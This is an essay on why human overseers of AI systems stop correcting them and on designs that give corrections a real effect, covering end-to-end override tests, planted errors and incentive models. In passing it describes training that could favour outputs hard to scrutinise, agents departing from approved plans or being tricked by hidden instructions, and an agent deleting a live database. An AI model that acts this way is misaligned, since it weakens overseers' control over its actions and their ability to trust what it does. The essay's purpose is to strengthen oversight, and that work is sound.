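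Yocco recommends showing users that their corrections have influenced the system, and writes that the visibility of the influence "matters more than its magnitude". That may be true of motivation, but the advice could do harm. If a correction has only a trivial effect, showing users that it had an effect would leave the errors in place, much as a dummy stop button would.

Yocco's account and Anthropic's data seem to conflict. As they gained experience, Yocco's users withdrew, while Claude Code's users interrupted more often. Both could be right if the two groups had different amounts of control. A coding agent stops when a user interrupts it, and users who dislike it can often choose another. Someone whose employer has bought a pricing tool may have no way to change what it does next time and no choice about using it. If this explains the difference, perceived futility should be more common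 where the employer chooses the software and corrections affect only the current case. Nobody has yet compared the two groups by asking them the same questions.

### When careless approvals become training data

Careless approvals may also weaken future oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs, and that training could make the damage worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. A tired overseer may approve a plan quickly because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then check the next model's work even less carefully.

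This could happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval but want correct work that somebody has checked. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers check less as they approve more | Anthropic's trial and the survey by Salerno and colleagues support this, with the trial comparing different people |
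| Developers use these approvals in training | Training on human feedback is common, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no measurement of how much permission approvals contribute |
| Training on approvals makes plans and summaries harder to scrutinise | Indirect: people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them, which gives training a reason to favour such models |
| These outputs weaken later oversight | Indirect: people mistake fluent answers and the presence of citations for accuracy |

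Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment that follows all four steps. The second is the most uncertain, because a company can record an approval without training on it. If it does train on approvals, the trial suggests they would be a poor guide. Suppose an agent requests 20 dangerous commands and users block them at the trial's rates. They would approve about 17 early in a session and 19 after many prompts. Tiredness adds only two or three approvals, but it cuts refusals from about three to one, and the refusals are what would teach the model not to make such requests.

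A smaller version of the loop can occur without training a model. Some researchers have proposed permission systems that learn from a user's past decisions and stop asking about actions the user usually approves. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. A system that treated a week of careless approvals as consent would remove prompts that the user might have read more carefully the following week.

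Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. They also consider the objection that better-aligned models will need less supervision. They reply that if alignment depends on human preferences, tired or careless raters could train models to reward carelessness. This reply applies less to training in which AI models give the feedback, which Mitchell and colleagues say is becoming more common. Human feedback would then have less influence, whether it was careless or careful.

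Perceived futility could be both a cause and a result of people no longer correcting an AI system. Yocco points out that users who stop correcting a system deprive it of the signals it needs to improve. If the system then makes the same mistakes for longer, their belief that nothing changes becomes more accurate, and colleagues who were still correcting it see less improvement for their effort. This would happen only if the developer uses corrections to improve the system.

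A developer could test the central part of the loop by training two copies of a model, one on approvals from rested overseers and the other on approvals from people who had already answered a hundred prompts. New overseers would then review plans from both copies, with the same errors planted in each, without knowing which copy they were supervising. If they missed more errors in the second copy's plans, training on careless approvals would have weakened oversight by people who hadn't given those approvals.

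## Oversight designs that give corrections a real effect

If an overseer has stopped correcting a system because it discards corrections, someone needs to repair the system. An overseer who wrongly believes that corrections fail needs proof that they last, and one who is tired needs rest or less to check. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, a bonus for effort would push the first overseer to spend hours making corrections that the system discards.

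### Testing whether corrections last

When overseers are right that their corrections have no effect, the remedy is to find where the corrections get lost and fix the problem there. A confirmation on the overseer's screen shows only that the first step worked. An end-to-end test follows a correction from the screen to the place where it should take effect, and checks it again after every update that could undo it.

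Suppose a tester puts 100 harmless errors into dummy records and corrects a random 50 of them through the interface that overseers use. A month later, 45 of the 50 corrected errors are still fixed. Routine updates have also fixed 4 of the 50 that the tester left alone. The contingency is the difference between the two rates, 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. If only 5 of the corrected errors had stayed fixed, it would be 0.02. The standard error is about 0.06 in both cases, so the test easily distinguishes a working system from one that discards nearly all corrections.

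Testers can check other interventions the same way. At Discord, a bug kept some accounts banned after they had been cleared. A tester could have cleared a wrongly flagged dummy account and tried to use it the next day. A tester could also deny an AI agent permission to delete a dummy file, let it finish the task, and check whether the file is still there. If overseers will send stop commands from their phones, the tester should send one from a phone.

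Dummy records used in a test may not take the same route as real ones, and a software update can break something that worked when it was tested. An organisation can deal with these problems by tracing a random sample of real corrections and repeating the test after each update. Somebody also needs the time and budget to repair any faults found.

### The cost of disagreeing

Even when overrides last, overseers may avoid them because they take too much effort. If an overseer can approve an output with one click but must write a report after each override, approving is easier. Requiring the same paperwork for both decisions removes this difference.

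Suppose an overseer reviews 200 outputs a day and overrides 10, and each override requires a two-minute form. Overrides then add 20 minutes of paperwork a day, and approvals add none. Requiring the form for all 200 decisions would take almost seven hours. Instead, the software could request a form for a random 5% of all decisions, approvals included, after the overseer has made them. The overseer would still fill in about 10 forms a day, but approving an output would no longer save time.

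Software can automatically record what an overseer changed, and developers can ask about the cases that matter to them. This addresses the objection one could raise that overrides deserve more explanation than approvals, since a mistaken override can do damage and developers need to know what was wrong. Equal paperwork for overrides and approvals would do less for overseers like the Polish clerks, who feared how a supervisor might react to the override itself.

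### Reporting what each correction changed

Outcome reports are mainly for overseers who wrongly think their corrections fail. A monthly report might show an overseer that 34 of their 40 corrections are still in force, that a senior reviewer reversed four, with reasons, and that a software fault erased two. If developers retrain the model every three months, the report could also list the corrections waiting for the next round, so the overseer would know why the same error keeps coming back.

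Some earlier research supports the idea. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) cites a finding that people participate more in social groups when they learn how others use their contributions. It also cites studies in which users of learning systems became frustrated and unsure what to do next when they couldn't see how their feedback had changed the system.

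A truthful report can also discourage overseers. An overseer who learns that only 4 of 40 corrections lasted will probably make fewer. But hiding the number would leave the overseer with an illusion of control, and the same report can go to whoever is responsible for fixing the problem. Reports may also backfire with people who fear they are training their replacement, such as some content moderators.

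The report should cover corrections and not every approved output, since a stream of green ticks can teach overseers to stop looking.

### Small adjustments to a forecast

Corrections also fail when somebody else can reject them, so another remedy is to let overseers overrule the system without anyone's consent. But the overseer may be wrong. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites several studies in which people made an algorithm's forecasts worse by adjusting them. It tests a compromise in which people can change the forecasts within limits.

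The studies aimed to reduce algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than people's. In the first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model, and they knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. A second study gave 816 people online the same task with different limits.

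| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

People who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors on average and earned more, because more of them used the model. In a third study, people who could modify the algorithm were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

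The size of the permitted change hardly affected people's choices. People who could adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles could remove at most 2 points of a 17.5-point average error, or about 11%, and they moved the forecasts by only 1.33 points on average. They wanted some influence over the result but did not seem to need much.

This is only partly good news for oversight, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured whether people were willing to *rely* on an algorithm, whereas an overseer's job is to notice when it is wrong. The size of the permitted change also matters much more for safety than it did for satisfaction. If a forecast is 60 percentiles out, a 2-point adjustment leaves almost all of the error. Letting people completely replace a limited number of forecasts was about as popular as letting them make small adjustments, and it suits oversight better because the most dangerous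 errors tend to be rare and large. An overseer who has used up the limit would still need a way to stop the next serious error, such as making another replacement with a colleague's agreement.

### Feedback to a system that never learned

Correcting a system may make people think worse of it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 people reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds. An AI system had supposedly drawn a box around each human face. Some participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers.

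In reality there was no AI system, and participants' answers had no effect. The researchers had prepared the boxes so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it appeared to be improving. The researchers suggest that correcting a mistake takes longer than noticing it, which makes the mistake easier to remember.

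The participants were also poor at judging whether their corrections had worked. Those who saw accuracy rise were more confident that the system had used their feedback than those who saw no change, but those who saw accuracy fall were not significantly less confident than either group. Overseers who must infer their influence from the system's performance could easily make similar mistakes, which is another reason to give them outcome reports.

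In the 2020 experiment, only the people who corrected boxes heard that the system was learning, so the effect of correcting could not be separated from the effect of hearing this. The 2026 paper separates the two in an experiment with 107 people and a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Telling people that the system was learning had no significant effect on their trust or on how accurate they thought it was. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who only marked the photographs. But the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or accuracy ratings, so the experiment supports the 2020 finding less strongly than the paper's abstract suggests.

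Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted passages into history and computer science. Some participants could also change the list of words that had supposedly led to each answer, though the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. Participants tended to think that the program was improving, although its accuracy never changed.

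Being able to give feedback seems to reduce people's frustration with an AI model. In *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues studied how explanations affect people's views of a model when they can or can't give it feedback. They found that being able to give feedback reduced frustration, according to *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of related research. People were most frustrated when they saw explanations of the model's answers but couldn't respond.

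The experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues measured what people thought of a system, not whether they looked harder for its errors when they believed it was learning. They also excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of either the errors or the correct outputs, which would have removed the least attentive people. Lower trust could even be useful in an overseer at risk of complacency. But too little trust is also dangerous. The 2020 paper mentions train operators who distrusted automated alarms and switched them off, after which accidents increased significantly.

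### Sham control

Participants in the 2026 face-detection experiment who heard that the system was learning rated the statement "The system correctly uses my feedback" at 4.71 out of 7 on average, although the system had used none of their feedback. An organisation could therefore create at least a mild belief in control without providing any. In earlier experiments, a stop button that people never pressed helped them persist at later tasks, and a choice that made no difference slowed the decline in their attention. Sham control might make overseers more attentive too.

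Suppose a convincing override button that does nothing raises the share of errors that an overseer spots and tries to correct from 40% to 80%. No errors are fixed in either case, so the risk is unchanged, and it could rise if managers see how diligent the overseer is and remove another safeguard. If 90% of corrections lasted, the same increase would double the number of errors fixed, from 36 in 100 to 72.

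Sham control may also stop working once people find out about it. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision-maker less if their input was ignored. They also cite a study in which AI users who felt their feedback had no meaningful effect were more frustrated than if they had been unable to give feedback at all. An overseer who has found one useless button has good reason to doubt the next one, even if it works. A useless button would also fail to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires overseers to be able to reverse an output.

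### Fewer decisions, with more time for each

Making corrections last will not help overseers who have too much to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products in April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve individual actions. A single coding task can produce dozens of approval requests.

In design workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted to feel that their contribution was meaningful. Because these were workshops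 and not a trial, they show what overseers prefer, which may differ from what catches the most errors.

An automated check can free up an overseer's time by handling routine actions. Suppose the overseer has 30 minutes to review 120 commands, or 15 seconds each. If software safely deals with 110 of them, the overseer has three minutes for each of the other 10.

Reviewing a plan, or a finished batch of related changes, also replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps only because plans contain more to object to. But one careless approval then covers much more, and the agent may not follow the plan. Software can reduce these risks by comparing the agent's actions with the plan and pausing the agent when they differ. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, should still need separate approval.

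Setting limits in advance on which files and services an agent can use also cuts the number of decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that these limits tend to loosen, because users keep clicking "always allow" and nothing tightens them again. They blame permissions that were too broad for the task for a 2025 incident in which an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database. Permissions that expire would help, but users would have to answer more requests.

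Breaks and rotation address fatigue as well. A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's watchers, and moving people between jobs could also keep their skills fresh. But newcomers don't know the system's usual faults, so shifts should overlap and teams should keep a list of known problems. Rotation can also hide futility, because the team's override rate will look healthy all year if each new overseer makes corrections for a few weeks before discovering that they disappear.

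### Supports for attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues list many of these measures in an inventory of ways to support overseers, which they divide into six categories.

| Category | Examples | Cause of inaction it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's, or answer a question about what their approval rests on | Complacency |
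| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone, batch review, automated checks | Approval fatigue |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and override rates, planted errors, audits | None directly, but it can reveal fatigue and complacency |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, practice in judging its output | Lack of skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Fatigue |
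| Role design | Overseers with relevant expertise and no stake in approval, no targets that punish careful checking | Lack of skill, fear of punishment |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures. Some, such as breaks and planted errors, work even when an overseer is too tired to notice the problem. They argue for this inventory of measures but do not test it. None of its six categories concerns whether a correction lasts, so an organisation could adopt something from each and still discard its overseers' overrides.

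Recording a view first also gives an organisation something to audit later, as Mitchell and colleagues note. If an overseer writes that a claim is valid, sees that the AI has rejected it, and then approves the rejection, the record shows that they disagreed and gave way. It doesn't show whether they felt that overriding was futile, feared blame or changed their mind, but it makes it much less likely that they failed to look at the claim. The disadvantage is that the overseer has to repeat the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

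Monitoring overseers can create two problems. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge performance instead of improving oversight. It is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are rewarded for it. Overseers rewarded for long review times can leave a window open while they do something else, and those rewarded for overrides can reject outputs that were fine.

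Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an overseer who misses a planted error could be given a break, rotation or retraining. The employer should first ask privately whether the overseer saw the error. Retraining won't help someone who saw it but didn't correct it because they expected the correction to have no effect.

### Why reliable AI is expensive to check

Overseers also need a reason to check carefully, and that reason is harder to provide as AI improves. Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The employer usually can't see how carefully someone checks, so it pays for accurate results. But when the AI is nearly always right, an overseer who does nothing gets nearly the same results as one who checks everything.

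Suppose a careful check costs the overseer 10 cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors. Each remaining error costs the employer $1,000. The employer pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct, and can't fine the overseer for the others. Checking is worth the overseer's effort only if

bonus × AI's error rate × 0.80 ≥ $0.10

If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus of $1.25 per correct output is enough. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be $12.50, and the employer pays it for almost every output because almost every output is correct.

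| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Employer's cost per output with checking | Employer's cost per output without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.25 | $21.23 | $100 |
| 2.5% | $5.00 | $9.98 | $25 |
| 1.5% | $8.33 | $11.31 | $15 |
| 1% | $12.50 | $14.48 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $125 | $125.18 | $1 |

(The costs include both the bonuses and the errors that remain.)

At an error rate of 1%, the employer does better without checking, even though each check would prevent $8 of expected losses for 10 cents' worth of effort. A better AI can also cost the employer more overall. When the error rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5%, the lowest available cost rises from $9.98 to $11.31. Bastani and Cachon therefore expect some employers to delay adopting better AI, to prefer a less reliable system, or to stop checking and accept occasional failures.

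If a bonus depends on the final output and only 20% of corrections last, it has to be five times as large as it would be if they all lasted. At an error rate of 2.5%, it would rise from $5 to $25. Repairing the system is likely to be cheaper than paying people enough to keep making corrections despite the fault.

The model assumes overseers check only when the reward justifies the effort, but many probably also care about doing the job well. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* argues that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Making checks easier, as Cachon recommends in that article, should help regardless of what motivates overseers. In the example, halving the effort would halve the bonus. It also helps if an AI system is predictably weak at certain tasks, because overseers then know where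 to look.

### Paying people to catch planted errors

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to keep people checking an AI's work grows without limit as its errors become rarer. This is true for complicated pay formulas as well as simple bonuses. It is also true if the employer spot-checks a random sample, since most of the sampled outputs would be correct even if the checker had made no effort.

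Their solution is to make the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks and to pay a bonus for each of these errors that the overseer corrects. In the example above, suppose 2% of outputs contain a planted error. The bonus then has to satisfy

bonus × 0.02 × 0.80 ≥ $0.10

so $6.25 is enough. The employer pays it for only 1.6% of outputs, which comes to 10 cents per output on average, plus the cost of preparing the errors. This cost stays the same however reliable the AI becomes. But the *value* of checking still falls. If the AI's own error rate were 0.01%, a check would prevent only 8 cents of expected losses and would no longer be worth making.

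Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real datasets with simulated workers, who responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes. Real overseers may learn to recognise planted errors and look only for those. Yin and colleagues recommend reusing mistakes that the AI has really made, which are harder to tell apart from new ones. If the overseer misses a planted error, the software must remove it before it affects a patient or customer.

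A more serious problem is that the bonus doesn't depend on whether real corrections last. An overseer could catch every planted error and earn every bonus while the system discarded all of their other corrections. The employer would then be paying for diligence that has no effect, as with sham control. An organisation that pays overseers to catch planted errors therefore also needs to test its overrides from end to end.

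### Diagnosing three teams

Suppose three teams oversee similar systems. A careful audit finds that 10% of each system's outputs are wrong, but each team overrides only 2%. The teams need different things, which a manager can see from three more measures but not from the override rate alone.

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Corrections still in force after a month | 10% | 90% | 90% |
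| Overseers' estimate of that share | 15% | 15% | 85% |
| Planted errors that overseers identify in private | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Likely cause of inaction | Accurate futility | Mistaken futility | Fatigue |
| First remedy | Repair the system | Show overseers that corrections last | Reduce the number of decisions and add breaks |

Team A sees most of the errors and knows that its corrections disappear. The organisation should repair the system, test it, and tell the team exactly what was wrong. Outcome reports alone would only confirm what the team already believes, and a bonus for more overrides would waste its time.

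Team B has a working system but doesn't believe it works, perhaps because an older version discarded corrections. If management has made false promises before, another announcement may not convince anyone. The overseers could each choose several corrections and check for themselves a month later whether they took effect. If they believe the results and still don't override errors they can identify, the manager should consider fear of blame, and then learned helplessness.

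Team C believes that corrections last but misses most of the errors. Fatigue, complacency or lack of skill could explain this, so the manager should repeat the test early in a shift, after a rest and with only a few outputs to review. If the team then finds 75% of the planted errors, fatigue is the most likely cause. If it still misses most of them with plenty of time, it probably needs training. Overseers who could spot the errors but confidently approve outputs they haven't checked are more likely to be complacent.

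Real teams may have more than one problem. If Team A stopped looking for errors after a year of lost corrections, it might find only 20% of planted errors and appear tired. The low share of corrections that last would suggest the underlying problem, so the manager should first make sure corrections last and then repeat the test.

The measures work only if overseers answer honestly. If their estimates affect their appraisals, they have a reason to say that everything works, so the organisation should collect the estimates anonymously and report all four measures for the team as a whole. It also needs enough planted errors. With 50 per team, it can easily distinguish 80% from 20%, but not 55% from 45%.

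### When people should check less

Some overseers may be doing a job that software does better. In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89%. If people also reviewed every command the check allowed, and caught the same 13.6% of the dangerous ones it missed, the combined rate would be about 90.5%. All that reading would stop only 1 or 2 more of every 100 dangerous commands.

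Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best arrangement was to automate cases where the AI was confident and give the uncertain ones to people. Also showing people the AI's predictions had a negligible benefit. People put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which suggests that asking them to check those cases would often achieve little.

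Under this approach, people would spend more time setting rules and auditing results. This could also make oversight feel less futile, because one good rule can prevent thousands of errors. But code has to enforce the rule, because an agent may not follow one written in plain language. Software can help write enforceable rules, but Wang and colleagues cite one system that produced only about 71% of the rules it needed.

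Passi and Singh argue that AI agents will always need human oversight, because failure is a normal part of turning a goal into a plan and a plan into actions. Agents misread what people want, make wrong assumptions and cut corners. Today's failures can't show that agents will always need oversight. Even if they do, people could provide it by auditing agents instead of approving each action.

Wang and colleagues' stronger objection to relying on automated checks is that software may lack information only the user has. For example, whether an agent should delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user works. An attacker who can trick the agent with hidden instructions might also trick an AI model that checks it. Wang and colleagues add that none of the 21 products they examined relied on an AI model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This is now weaker evidence,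 because Anthropic has since made an automated check the default in Claude Code.

Automating the confident cases also keeps people from noticing when the AI is confidently wrong, because they see only the uncertain cases. Random audits can find these errors if the errors are not too rare. If 1% of the confident cases are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If one in 100,000 is wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 300,000. For very rare disasters, hard limits on what the system can do are more useful than audits.

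Auditors can also give up if nobody acts on what they find. An organisation can test whether audits have an effect, just as it can test overrides. After an audit leads to a new rule, a tester can submit a case that breaks the rule and check whether the system stops it.
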